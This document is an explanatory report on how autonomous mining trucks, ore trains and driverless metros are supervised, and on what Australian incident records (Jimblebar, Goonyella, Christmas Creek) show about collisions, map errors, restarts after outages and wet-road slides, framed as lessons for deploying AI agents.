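# What incident records from autonomous mining and automated metro systems reveal about deploying AI agents

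## How driverless trucks, ore trains and metros are kept safe

Autonomous haul trucks, ore trains and metros run without drivers in areas that one company or agency controls, while people supervise them from a control room. The metros came first, with driverless transit lines opening in Kobe, Japan, in 1981 and in Lille, France, in 1983. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review for the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, dates the first commercial driverless haul trucks to 2008, in Chile and Australia. In 2018, the mining company Rio Tinto made its first delivery of iron ore by driverless train, over 280 km from mine to port.

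Operators of these machines generally have to report serious incidents to a regulator, and regulators and accident investigators publish part of what they learn. This public record covers more than a decade and shows how supervised autonomous machines fail in ordinary work. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for detailed descriptions of mining incidents involving automated equipment and found them only in Australia.

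An AI agent uses an AI model and tools such as a browser, code editor or command line to carry out a task over many steps. Its user typically sets a goal, grants some permissions, and checks the work occasionally or only at the end. Anyone deploying an agent has to decide where it may act, who watches it, how that person can stop it or take over, and what happens when other people are working on the same files or accounts. Mine and metro operators have faced versions of these questions for years, with machines that can kill someone if the operators get the answers wrong. Some of their answers may not apply to agents, because a truck follows a surveyed road and an agent may have no fixed route.

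### How many are running

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 driverless haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still carry a driver. A year earlier, the trade publication Mining Technology used the same company's data to report 3,832 trucks, up from 2,080 in July 2024, and expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The 2026 count already exceeds that forecast, although the two counts may not treat autonomous-ready trucks in the same way.

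Nearly all of the latest year's growth in driverless trucks was in China, which had 2,090 in July 2025 and 3,843 in July 2026, about two-thirds of the world total. In 2022 the world had only 1,070, two-thirds of them in Australia. The incident reports mostly describe Australian mines, so they come from what is now a minority of the fleet. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) notes that the early fleets at those mines were made mainly by Caterpillar and Komatsu.

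### One haul cycle

A haul truck takes a load from an excavator, drives to a crusher or a waste dump, tips the load and returns for another. An autonomous haulage system consists of the trucks, maps, radio network and control software that do this work without drivers. The trucks that Komatsu automates carry between 200 and 400 tons each.

Surveyors first measure the pit, then a worker called a builder uses the control software to draw roads, intersections and dumping areas on the survey. Digging constantly changes the pit, so the builder has to keep updating this map. A mining recruiter's advertisement for an *Autonomous Controller & Builder* lists keeping the virtual road network "consistently up to date" among the duties. The builder also draws geofences, which are software boundaries that machines must not cross.

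Trucks use satellite positioning and gyroscopes to locate themselves on a map, so errors in the map can cause driving errors. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a case in which an incorrect boundary let a driverless drill rig cross a row of cones into an area where a staffed rig was working. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, concerns a different mapping problem, in which a mine had released a turning loop in the control system but had not marked it out in the pit.

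Komatsu's system uses two programs to direct its trucks, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* (2018). Dispatch assigns trucks to loading and dumping points, and FrontRunner guides them there. Dispatch also tracks every machine's location, so the two programs have to work together closely.

The control system reserves the next stretch of each driverless truck's route, called the permission line, and the truck may move only within it. As the truck advances, the system extends the line in front and frees the road behind. Two driverless trucks cannot hold the same part of an intersection at the same time, so one waits. The idea dates back to at least 2004, when *Permission system for controlling interaction between autonomous vehicles in mining operation* (Burns and Parfenov), a patent from the company that created Dispatch, proposed dividing a mine into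 "permission zones" within which a vehicle could move freely, subject to preset limits.

Driverless trucks avoid each other by reserving stretches of road, which works well because they all keep to their reservations. But people also drive graders, water carts, bulldozers and light vehicles in the pit, and nothing physically stops them from crossing a permission line. An area where people or staffed vehicles work among autonomous machines is called a mixed zone, and most of the remaining safety equipment exists because of these zones.

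Each staffed vehicle in the zone carries positioning and radio equipment, and the control system keeps driverless trucks out of a space around it called the safety bubble. When a bubble moves across the lane of an approaching truck, the truck brakes. If a staffed vehicle loses its radio connection, the system can no longer track it, and nearby trucks stop as a precaution. A vehicle without the equipment has no bubble, so it needs an escort.

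The driver of a staffed vehicle also has a site awareness display, a screen that shows where driverless trucks are and where they are heading. Komatsu's version shows a map of the pit, with a bold coloured line extending from each truck and a bubble drawn around every machine. The display helps only if the driver looks at it and reads it correctly. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes near misses in which one driver misjudged a truck's position from the screen at night, another was zooming out to find the permission line as the truck turned towards him, and a third was looking down at a screen between the front seats.

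Obstacle detection has to handle anything without a radio, such as a fallen rock, an animal or a person on foot. Caterpillar's trucks use lidar, which measures distances with laser light. *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (Caterpillar, 2022) describes a unit with 64 lasers mounted on a cylinder that turns ten times a second. Together, the lasers fire over a million times a second. Depending on what they hit, the truck slows, stops or sounds its horn. Komatsu's trucks carry both radar and lasers.

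Dirt can cover these sensors, and they can miss small, dark or transparent objects. Staff at mines told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that detection was not effective in reverse and that trucks had backed into things. Even with a perfect sensor, a truck cannot stop in time if an obstacle appears within its braking distance. Controllers also cannot directly see how slippery a road is. They rely on people in the pit to report when rain or a water cart has left it wet, so that they can slow the trucks.

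At the loading point, the excavator signals the truck to move into position under its bucket, and the truck then hauls its load to the dump. Interlocks can make dumping safer, for example by preventing a truck from tipping into a closed crusher. An override is a command a person uses to bypass such a protection. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of a software error that let a controller bypass the crusher interlock and tip a truck's load anyway.

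One controller oversees many driverless trucks at once. A Komatsu executive told Equipment World that a good operator could run up to 30 trucks once the digging and dumping points were in the system. In an interview quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, a controller at an Australian mine put the average at 25, with one builder working alongside. The controller handles radio calls, requests for access to the autonomous area, network faults and breakdowns. Komatsu fits an emergency stop button in the control room and in every vehicle in the system. Pressing any of these buttons halts all the driverless trucks in operation.

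### Running, exception mode and suspended

A driverless truck that is running has an assigned job, a permission line and a clear road. When it stops, its next action depends on its mode, and two parked trucks can look much alike but be in different modes.

In exception mode, the truck has stopped because it detected a problem, such as an obstacle or a safety bubble in its lane, and it will drive on without anyone's approval once the problem is gone. A suspended truck stays where it is until a person releases it. Western Australia's mines department (DMIRS) treats this difference as critical to the safety of anyone on foot, and its *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) labels exception mode an "unsafe mode to approach". Indicator lights on the truck show its mode, and the horn sounds twice before the truck moves forward.

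Driverless trucks are probably designed to restart by themselves because they stop so often. When Caterpillar first fitted lidar, its trucks halted nearly 200 times a day for dust, and a mine could hardly send someone to release a truck each time. The drawback is that the event that lets a truck restart may happen far away from it. Suppose a truck is waiting because a light vehicle's safety bubble blocks the road. If a controller deactivates that vehicle in the software, the bubble disappears and the truck sets off, even if someone is standing next to it.

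Trucks also have a manual mode, in which someone drives from the cab. A takeover, when a person assumes direct control of a machine that had been running by itself, carries its own risks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a worker who accidentally switched a truck to manual while calibrating it from the cab. Fifteen seconds later, the truck ran up the earth bank at the side of the road. In another case, a worker started a stopped truck and drove it up a ramp before its equipment had begun to broadcast its position. Nothing in the cab had warned the worker of the delay, and a passing driverless truck hit the worker's truck.

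### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The AutoHaul system runs Rio Tinto's driverless iron ore trains in the Pilbara, a remote region in the north of Western Australia. It serves 16 mines and two ports, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The trade outlet Safe to Work puts the fleet at about 50 trains.

Staff in Perth, about 1,500 km from the railway, set each train's route. Once the train is moving, computers on board and in the company's Operations Centre drive it. As on other railways, a signalling system sets how far the train may travel, and the onboard computer controls its speed so that it can stop before that point. The Perth staff monitor progress, change routes and respond to faults.

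A train has no steering, so it avoids many of the difficulties of haul trucks. Nobody has to draw a new road each week, and a train cannot slide out of its lane on a wet ramp. But an AutoHaul train is about 2.4 km long and cannot stop quickly or swerve, so detecting an obstacle ahead helps much less than it would with a truck. Safety depends on keeping the track clear, which is hardest at the network's 42 public level crossings, where the track crosses roads that Rio Tinto does not control.

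Distance matters most when something on a driverless train breaks, because nobody is on board to walk along the wagons and look for a leaking brake hose. Workers have to travel to the train, sometimes across a long stretch of desert, and coordinate by radio with the controllers. Until the workers arrive, the controllers have to judge the train's condition from its instrument data alone.

### Automated metros

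Metro engineers describe how much of the driving a system does by its grade of automation. The scale runs from 0 to 4.

| Grade | Who drives | Who handles doors and emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight | The driver |
| 1 | A driver, with equipment that can brake the train if the driver goes too fast or too far | The driver or other staff on board |
| 2 | The system, between stations, with a driver in the cab who starts each run | The driver |
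| 3 | The system | An attendant on board |
| 4 | The system | The system and the control room |

Grade 4 is unattended train operation. Going from grade 2 to grade 4 removes a driver who, besides operating the controls, watches the track, notices odd noises and smells, and calms passengers when the train stops in a tunnel. Operators replace some of the driver's work with equipment. Platform screen doors keep people off the track at stations, fences keep them off elsewhere, and many trains have a bar at the front that triggers the brakes if it hits something.

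Many unattended lines keep trains apart with communications-based train control, in which each train continually reports its position by radio. The train estimates how far it has travelled by measuring the rotation of its wheels, and corrects the estimate each time it passes over a transponder at a known point on the track. Trackside computers collect the reports and send each train a point it must not pass, usually some distance behind the train in front. The onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop before that point, and applies the emergency brakes if the train goes faster.

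The calculation depends on the stopping distance, which is roughly *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the braking rate. A train moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a two-second delay and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, travels 40 metres during the delay and 200 while braking, or 240 metres in all. At half that speed it needs 70 metres. Designers of real systems assume weaker braking than they expect and add a margin for errors in the reported position.

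The signalling system keeps a space clear around each train, called its protective bubble. This bubble resembles the safety bubble at a mine, but on a metro in normal service every vehicle on the track is a train under the same system, so nobody can drive into the bubble by misreading a screen. The bubble depends on the train's position reports. If those reports stop, the system has to block the track around the train's last known position, and the trains behind it stop.

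Controllers supervise trains from an operations control centre. They watch the timetable, monitor platforms and carriages on camera, speak to passengers over intercoms and send commands to trains, for example to restart equipment after a fault. When remote commands fail, a member of staff has to reach the train, open its driving panel and drive it by hand, normally at low speed. Some of the automatic protection may then be off, so safety depends on staff following a written procedure and communicating by radio, both of which they may have practised only rarely.

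### Codes and standards

The main guidance for driverless trucks in Western Australia is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice that mine operators, manufacturers and the regulator wrote together. The 2015 edition is still in use, though it cites a 1994 mine safety act that newer work health and safety law has largely replaced. A mine can meet its legal duties in another way if the result is at least as safe, but courts may use the code as evidence of what the industry knows about a hazard. Under the code, the builders of a system should pass on what they know about the remaining risks, and its operators should train people, control access and investigate incidents. Machines should fail to a safe state, and an autonomous mine should be at least as safe as a conventional one even when it loses communications.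 The code does not apply to trains or to remote operations centres, which is an awkward gap because more and more controllers work in such centres.

The international standard for the same machines is ISO 17757. Its second edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), was reviewed in 2024 and remains current. Among other things, it requires a visible indication of the machine's mode, a way to stop the machine remotely, checks that the map is still valid, and protection against a single human error switching the mode. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the standard concentrates too much on failing parts, when accidents can happen with every part working as designed. They describe the code's late and brief mention of human factors as "too little, and too late!" Newer work may fill some of the gap. ISO 7334, *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), defines levels of automation, and a working draft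 from ISO, also titled *Earth-moving machinery* (2026), describes how to check automated controls using methods from human-factors research.

Metros have separate standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 62290 is a series on the management and control of urban trains, and its first part defines the grades of automation. IEC 62267 (2009) sets safety requirements for driverless and unattended lines, including precautions for people on the track and at the platform edge. It applies only to trains on an exclusive guideway, which no road or footpath crosses. AutoHaul has level crossings, so the standard does not cover it. Its ore trains instead come under Australia's general rail safety law, which requires the operator to show the national regulator that it can manage the risks.

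## Jimblebar, 2014: a driverless truck turns into a water cart

During the night shift on 16 August 2014, driverless trucks were hauling waste at Jimblebar, a BHP mine in Western Australia. The controller sent one of them right at an intersection and around a loop to reach an excavator on the pit floor. A driver was coming the other way in a water cart, a tanker that sprays haul roads to keep the dust down. The truck turned across the cart's path. The driver realised where the truck was going and tried to get clear, but the two vehicles collided. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

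This account comes from WorkSafe WA's Significant Incident Report No. 226. The regulator left out the mine's name and the date, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick give both.

The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, and the mine had released them for trucks to use, but nobody had put up a sign or marked the ground in the pit. A driver on that road at night would have had little reason to expect a truck to turn there.

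### Direct and contributory causes

According to WorkSafe WA, the direct causes were that the two vehicles' paths crossed, that the mine had released the loop without marking the intersection or telling people what the loop was for, and that the truck could not stop in time once it detected the cart. The contributory causes were that the mine's process for planning and assigning roads in the control system was inadequate, and that the cart's driver, who had a site awareness display, was "not fully aware" of the truck's intended path.

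The truck followed a road that the mine had drawn and released. Its permission line could not stop a person driving a water cart, so the two could collide without anything on the truck breaking.

The poor process for changing roads looks like a more important cause than the display, even though the regulator lists that process as contributory. Listing the display among the causes could suggest that the driver should have caught the mine's mistake. With no sign on the road and no announcement, the display was probably the driver's only advance warning, and the driver would have had to look at it during the few seconds that mattered. A sign would have warned every driver on every shift.

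Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining came out the following year. As Haight and Burgess-Limerick summarise it, its examples of what can go wrong include failing to update a map and failing to tell people about changes to the system. Regulators evidently think that mines still need the warning. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025) repeated the causes of the Jimblebar collision in full for mines in New South Wales, more than ten years after it happened. A month later, the regulator published a fact sheet on this type of accident, *Collision of equipment in autonomous function* (2025), which lists proximity detection and "fit-for-purpose autonomous systems" among the critical controls that mines should review. Western Australia now has a separate code for road design, WorkSafe WA's *Road and Traffic Management at Western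 Australian Mines* (2026), which also covers the traffic management plan.

### Why the truck could not stop

The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, when it detected the cart in its path. Its stopping distance follows the same formula as a train's, *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). Suppose that the truck takes one second to respond and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. Both figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from Jimblebar. The truck travels 11.1 metres before braking and 24.7 metres while braking, so it needs about 36 metres to stop.

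The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions, as these illustrative cases show:

| Speed | Response time | Braking rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 1 second | 2.5 m/s² | 36 m |
| 40 km/h | 2 seconds | 2.5 m/s² | 47 m |
| 40 km/h | 1 second | 1.5 m/s² | 52 m |
| 20 km/h | 1 second | 2.5 m/s² | 12 m |

The water cart was moving as well. In the 36-metre case, the truck takes about 5.4 seconds to stop. If the cart was also doing 40 km/h and its driver did not brake, it would have travelled 60 metres in that time.

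A sensor with a longer range might not have helped much. Until the truck began to turn, the cart was presumably ordinary oncoming traffic, and a truck that braked for every oncoming vehicle would get little work done. The conflict arose only when the two paths crossed, and by then the gap was too short.

Mines in Western Australia got a feature to deal with this problem only after the water cart collision. It predicts where a staffed vehicle is heading, so that a driverless truck can slow down before their paths meet. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, *World Safety Journal*, 2022) describes the feature and analyses haul truck incidents from the 2014 to the 2018 financial year at one mine in the state, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar. At 40 km/h, each extra second of warning gives the truck another 11 metres, so three seconds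 would come close to covering the whole stopping distance in the first example.

The feature works even when the driver is not looking at a screen, but it depends on the staffed vehicle broadcasting its position and on the driver continuing roughly as predicted. It is harder to allow for a driver who swerves at the last moment, as the one at Jimblebar may have done.

### Drivers who misread the screen

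Jimblebar was one of many similar incidents. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the Western Australian regulator's published summaries of incidents between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common kind of driverless truck incident, a staffed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and made it brake. They found 18 of these, and the vehicles collided in seven. The staffed vehicles included bulldozers, graders, light vehicles and water carts.

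The summaries are only a few sentences long, so they seldom explain why a driver was in the wrong place. Several do mention problems with the site awareness display, and the problems differ.

In March 2016, another water cart driver was wetting part of a pit and drove onto an active haul road. The driver saw a driverless truck on the screen and judged that there was enough room to turn, but a symbol on a map is a poor guide to how soon a loaded truck will arrive. The truck was approaching from an angle that made it harder for it to detect the cart. When it detected the cart, it braked, its wheels locked, and the vehicles collided.

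The night-time near miss in which a driver misjudged a truck's position happened in June 2019. A lighting tower shining at the water cart's windscreen made it hard to see the intersection, so the driver relied on the display instead. The cart stopped three metres from the truck. An error in reading the display matters most when the driver is using it in place of their own view of the road, as this driver was.

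In January 2015, a light vehicle driver saw a truck's lights and wanted to know which way it would go. The scale of the map made this difficult, and he was zooming out to find a permission line. The two vehicles stopped between five and ten metres apart.

The driver who was looking down at a screen between the front seats came within about four metres of a truck. Investigators blamed the distraction, but the road layout also contributed. The vehicles met at a Y-shaped intersection that breached the mine's own traffic plan, and the mine was already rebuilding it as a T. As at Jimblebar, the driver's lapse was dangerous partly because the mine had not yet fixed a problem at the site.

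A larger screen, mounted in the driver's line of sight and set to zoom automatically, might have prevented some of these incidents. Drivers would still have to take their eyes off the road to find out what is about to happen on it. In a conventional pit, they can hear some of this over the radio. Pascoe and colleagues note that truck drivers had to radio for permission before passing another vehicle, and that these calls ended when the trucks became driverless. A "subtle beep" from the display replaced them.

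Bulldozer operators had particular trouble. They have to watch the blade and the ground as they clear spilled rock from around the excavator. The control system creates new lanes for trucks as the loading position changes, and a lane can switch from one side of the excavator to the other. Operators who were not watching the screen were surprised to find trucks coming into their work area. The mine's own log lists 66 driverless truck incidents involving clean-up machines, more than any other kind of vehicle. This figure is not directly comparable with the 18 above, because the log includes many minor events that the mine would not have had to report to the regulator.

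In *Lessons for the safe implementation of automation in mining*, Burgess-Limerick and Haight want mines to deal with these problems before buying a system. They would require suppliers to include a plan for fitting the technology to the people who will use it. This seems sensible, since control room staff told the same researchers that suppliers were slow to change an interface once it was in use.

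Drivers may also have more trucks to keep track of in future. Early adopters mostly kept staffed haul trucks away from driverless ones, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that newer sites are mixing them. One mine with 82 trucks to convert was doing so gradually because its roads were too complicated to run two separate fleets. A new Australian coal mine planned to use driverless trucks for waste and staffed trucks for coal on the same main haul roads. Staff there said the hardest part had been the amount of training, because everyone on site had to learn how to behave around the driverless trucks.

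### A driver who kept going

In January 2018, a driverless truck was about to turn right at an intersection, with its permission line showing the turn. A light vehicle approached from the opposite direction, much as the water cart had at Jimblebar. The truck had already slowed for the turn and braked to a stop. The light vehicle carried on through the intersection, passing less than ten metres in front of the truck. The light vehicle's driver should have given way under the pit's rules, and did not stop, make an emergency call or tell a supervisor. The evidence came from replays of the truck's data.

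Haight and Burgess-Limerick doubt that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck at that distance. They think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop and deliberately drove in front of it. This would be over-trust, in which people take more risks because they expect a machine to protect them.

The replay does not show what the driver was thinking. An inattentive driver might also have kept going, then kept quiet to avoid trouble. But over-trust is a plausible explanation, because people who work near driverless trucks regularly see them stop for other vehicles. Relying on the truck to stop is dangerous because its brakes are then the only protection left. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that if the truck had lost its grip on the road, as trucks at several mines have done in the wet, the driver could have died.

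The explanations call for different remedies. A better display would help a driver who had lost track of the truck, but not one who knew where it was and went anyway. Making the trucks better at stopping might encourage more drivers to do the same. A mine could instead check the replays for drivers who make trucks brake, and talk to them before anyone gets hurt. The driver in this case had reported nothing, so without the replay the mine might never have found out.

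### Unmarked vehicles and lost escorts

Pascoe and colleagues count four incidents in which a vehicle without positioning equipment became separated from its escort. In one, the escort broke down. The driverless trucks could still detect the other vehicle with lasers and radar, but these sensors could not distinguish a vehicle from a road divider or a tumbleweed, and the control system could not predict the vehicle's path.

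Escorts can also fail because of a misunderstanding. The Government of British Columbia (2023) published a case from a Canadian mine in which a loader operator was waiting for a guide into the autonomous zone. A supervisor drove in, and the operator followed in the loader, presumably mistaking the supervisor for the guide. The supervisor heard the loader behind, signalled to the operator to pull over, and led the loader out to a safe area. The mine had a sound rule about who could enter, but apparently nothing at the entrance stopped a vehicle that broke it.

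### When the software map is wrong

At Jimblebar, the software contained a road that drivers could not see on the ground. The reverse happened in the drill rig incident of May 2018, when a row of cones marked the edge of an area where people were working, but the software boundary did not match the cones.

Staff had just updated the boundary so that the driverless rig could move to another part of the drilling area. As it moved, it crossed the cones. Workers saw it behind a staffed rig and called the control room, and the controller stopped it about 15 metres away. The geofence had kept the rig inside the line that staff had drawn, but the line was in the wrong place. People nearby prevented a collision because they could see the mistake and knew whom to call.

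Obstacle detection might have stopped the rig before it hit anything, but it did not prevent a collision in another case from the same year. In October 2018, a driverless rig on its way to a new drilling area ran into a parked light vehicle. The mine stood down its other driverless rigs while it tested their hazard detection. The summary that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote gives no reason for the failure.

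Pascoe and colleagues found similar mismatches between the haul trucks' maps and the ground. Staff have to survey each new pile of dumped rock and add it to the map, and when they had not, trucks reversed into the pile. In one case, the mine had planned its dumping from the wrong survey.

Some trucks reversed over earth banks that were missing from the map. A truck would detect the bank and stop, but someone would override the detection and the truck would carry on towards its assigned dumping point on the other side. The technicians deciding whether to override were working from the virtual map, where the way could appear clear. An override like this is safe only if the person can check the ground independently, for example through a camera or a colleague in the pit.

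The article recommends that people check a digital model against the physical site before they let automated machines use it. At Jimblebar, this could have meant driving around the new loop and looking for its signs before releasing it. For the drill rig, someone could have compared the new boundary with the cones. The checks are simple, but a mine would have to repeat them whenever a builder changed the map, and staff under pressure to keep trucks moving would have a reason to skip them.

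### Work areas that nobody had locked

People have to keep even a correct map up to date with what is happening in the pit. At Jimblebar, workers in light vehicles sometimes had to close the area around an excavator to inspect the machine, change operators or deal with a breakdown. Before automation, truck drivers were supposed to hear about the closure over the radio and stay out, but some missed the call and drove in.

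With driverless trucks, the worker in the light vehicle closes the area by pressing a button that locks it in the software. Pascoe and colleagues found that the locks kept trucks out, but that trucks drove into the area when workers forgot to set a lock or did not press the button properly. They linked six incidents to software zones that were missing or badly applied.

The lock is probably still an improvement on the radio call, since one press of a button holds back every truck. But it also concentrates the risk, because if a worker forgets the lock, the area stays open to the whole fleet. The safety of the people inside then depends on whether each truck detects something in its way. If one driver missed a radio call, the others might still have heard it, and that driver might have seen people working and stopped.

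### Goonyella, 2023: a truck reverses into an excavator

The control system can also be wrong about what a person is doing. In August 2023, a driverless circuit at a Queensland coal mine lost communications. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), the excavator's operator rested the bucket on the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning to the cab, communications came back, and a truck already in position for loading began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom away in time. The truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm, but nobody was hurt.

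Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* identified the mine as Goonyella, which BHP owns jointly with Mitsubishi. The magazine could find no earlier collision between a driverless truck and an excavator in Australia. Excavators had struck driverless trucks before, as the incidents at Jimblebar show, so the magazine presumably meant that it had found no earlier case of the truck hitting the excavator. Separating people from machines is especially hard during loading. No manufacturer had automated the excavator, so an operator was always in the area where the trucks reversed.

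Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the incident "a failure in safety systems". Both can be right if the truck was designed to resume work when the network returned, because it could do so without any fault and still endanger someone who had climbed down in the meantime. Hill wanted clear rules for restarting machines and a ban on operating vehicles while a worker was on the ground in the area. Le Roux said that mine operators were responsible for working with manufacturers on controls such as proximity detection.

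The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asked other mines whether an alarm sounded before trucks restarted after an outage, whether the control room had to speak to every operator on the circuit first, and what the rules were for leaving a machine while communications were down. It also asked whether they had considered fitting excavators with sensors to detect an empty operator's seat. Of these measures, a seat sensor that held nearby trucks in place would have depended least on anyone remembering a procedure. The other measures would have given the operator a warning or a chance to tell the control room to wait.

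## Two collisions between driverless trucks in 2019: a lost network and a wet road

More than four years before the Goonyella incident, a driverless truck at another Australian mine also moved off after a network outage and hit a parked truck. Less than five weeks later, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar. Nobody was in any of the four trucks, so neither collision began with a driver misreading a screen.

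### Christmas Creek: a truck reverses after the network returns

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck reversed into a parked one at Fortescue Metals Group's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia. The state regulator's one-sentence public summary of the collision does not mention the network.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a fuller account from a newspaper, *The West Australian*. The truck lost communications and stopped. When the Wi-Fi came back, its lidar detected the parked truck behind it, and it stayed where it was but then reversed. *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, an article in the mine safety magazine AMSJ, cites the same newspaper as reporting that the back corner of the moving truck struck the other truck's cab.

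The evidence that the network played a part is thin. Burton (2019), in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, noted that the newspaper had cited no sources and that Fortescue declined to comment directly on its report. The trade press article *Not so autonomous* gives the Wi-Fi outage as the cause of the crash in its headline, but describes this only as "believed" in its text. However, AMSJ reported that Fortescue was investigating why the network had broken down, which suggests the company accepted there had been an outage.

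Even if the newspaper had every detail right, the outage explains only why the truck stopped. By the time it reversed, it was back in contact and had reportedly detected the obstacle. Perhaps the sensor lost sight of the parked truck, or the control system had the wrong position for it after the outage. Or someone may have overridden the detection, as technicians at Jimblebar did when trucks stopped at earth banks that were missing from the map. Each explanation would require a different fix, and the public record does not show which is right. Fortescue said it would share what it learned with regulators and the industry, and the regulator said it would review the company's internal report. Neither seems to have published the findings.

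Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". The company added that nobody had been at risk and that its driverless trucks had travelled 24.7 million km since 2012. That distance is weak evidence about how safely the trucks restart after an outage, because they covered almost all of it in normal operation.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick reply that there was clearly an error of some kind, involving communications between the truck and the control room, and that the result could have been very different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck. Their claim about communications rests on the press account. Their broader point that there was an error holds without that account, because a truck that backs into a parked vehicle has done something its operator did not want, whatever the cause.

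### Jimblebar: rain arrives before the speed limit

Jimblebar had been using only driverless haul trucks since November 2017. Two of them collided at about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*. An empty truck lost traction as a storm crossed the mine and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h on impact and the loaded one at 27 km/h. The public accounts do not give the empty truck's speed when it began to slide.

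BHP blamed rain that had damaged the road surface. Bulk Handling Review's *BHP autonomous trucks collide in the Pilbara* reported that operations resumed within hours.

Permission lines keep driverless trucks apart only if each truck can stay on its own line. Once the empty truck was sliding, it could no longer follow its line, and the loaded truck had little time to react.

The mine had a procedure for slowing its trucks in the wet but had not used it. In AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mine safety, said BHP attributed this to the sudden weather. The regulator issued an improvement notice, a formal order to fix a safety problem, to ensure the mine had adequate controls during the investigation. Chaplyn also said it was "critical that local conditions are verified", noting that some controllers work remotely in Perth.

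The regulator and BHP both investigated, but neither appears to have published its conclusions. It is therefore unclear how long the rain had been falling, whether anyone in the pit had reported it, and what BHP changed afterwards.

BHP was late because the storm came suddenly, which also exposes a weakness in the procedure. A driver who sees rain on the windscreen can slow down within seconds. With a driverless fleet, someone has to notice the rain and tell the controller, who then sets a speed zone on the map. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers two kilometres in three minutes. The procedure probably works well in steady rain that people have seen coming, but badly in a sudden downpour.

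Mining Technology pointed out that the state's 2015 code of practice had no specific guidance on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather. Mine operators still had to determine how much rain was too much, and who would decide late at night. WorkSafe WA's newer code on mine roads covers the design and maintenance of haul roads, which affect how well they drain.

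### How a driverless truck loses its grip

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that ten of the 53 driverless truck incidents in the Western Australian database involved a loss of traction. In some cases the road was wet from rain, and in others from a water cart the mine had sent out to control dust.

In July 2017, an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. It braked and slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane. Then it strayed from its programmed path, which triggered harder braking, and slid sideways into the earth bank at the edge of the road. The event took nine seconds. An initial investigation found that the mine had overwatered the ramp.

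The ramp had a slope of 7 degrees, which makes a slippery surface much more dangerous. Going downhill, a truck can slow at no more than *g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *θ* the angle of the slope and *μ* the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. If *μ* is 0.5 on a firm, dry road, a truck braking from 47 km/h on this ramp could stop in about 23 metres, not counting its response time. If water cut *μ* to 0.2, the truck would need about 113 metres. Below about 0.12, it could not slow down at all. The values of 0.5 and 0.2 are illustrative, since the summary gives no measurements of the road.

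A truck also needs tyre grip to steer. Hard braking uses up much of that grip, and a truck with locked wheels cannot follow a bend. A rule that makes a truck brake harder when it leaves its lane can therefore backfire on a wet road, because the truck is least able to steer just when it needs to steer back.

A similar sequence occurred in February 2016. A truck approaching an excavator on a recently watered road lost traction, braked and slid out of its lane. It recovered and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres, then crossed the edge again, which triggered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid another 20 metres and came to rest about four metres outside its lane. In May 2018, a truck on a waste ramp slid from wet ground onto dry, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab. In February 2020, less than a year after the Jimblebar collision, a driverless truck ran into the back of another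 on a ramp after rain.

None of these incidents hurt anyone. The trucks and the vehicles they hit were all driverless. In a mixed zone, a truck could just as easily slide into an occupied light vehicle.

In Jimblebar's own log for the 2014 to 2018 financial years, wet and slippery roads accounted for 116 of 432 driverless truck incidents (27%). Rough, wet or slippery roads played a part in only 32 of 566 incidents involving staffed trucks at the same mine. Per hour driven, such incidents were about four times as common for driverless trucks.

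Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether driverless trucks are more likely to lose traction than staffed ones, although they think an alert, experienced driver would probably notice a slippery road and adjust. The Jimblebar figures support that view but may exaggerate the difference, because a driverless truck's computer records every departure from its lane, while a driver who skids a little and recovers may never report it.

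Part of the problem is that nobody is in the truck to feel it slip. NSW Resources' *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, a guideline for mines in New South Wales, warns that developing problems are harder to spot quickly without an operator's senses. The truck's instruments can partly make up for this loss. In the July 2017 case, the truck responded to the loss of traction only once it was already sliding on a steep bend.

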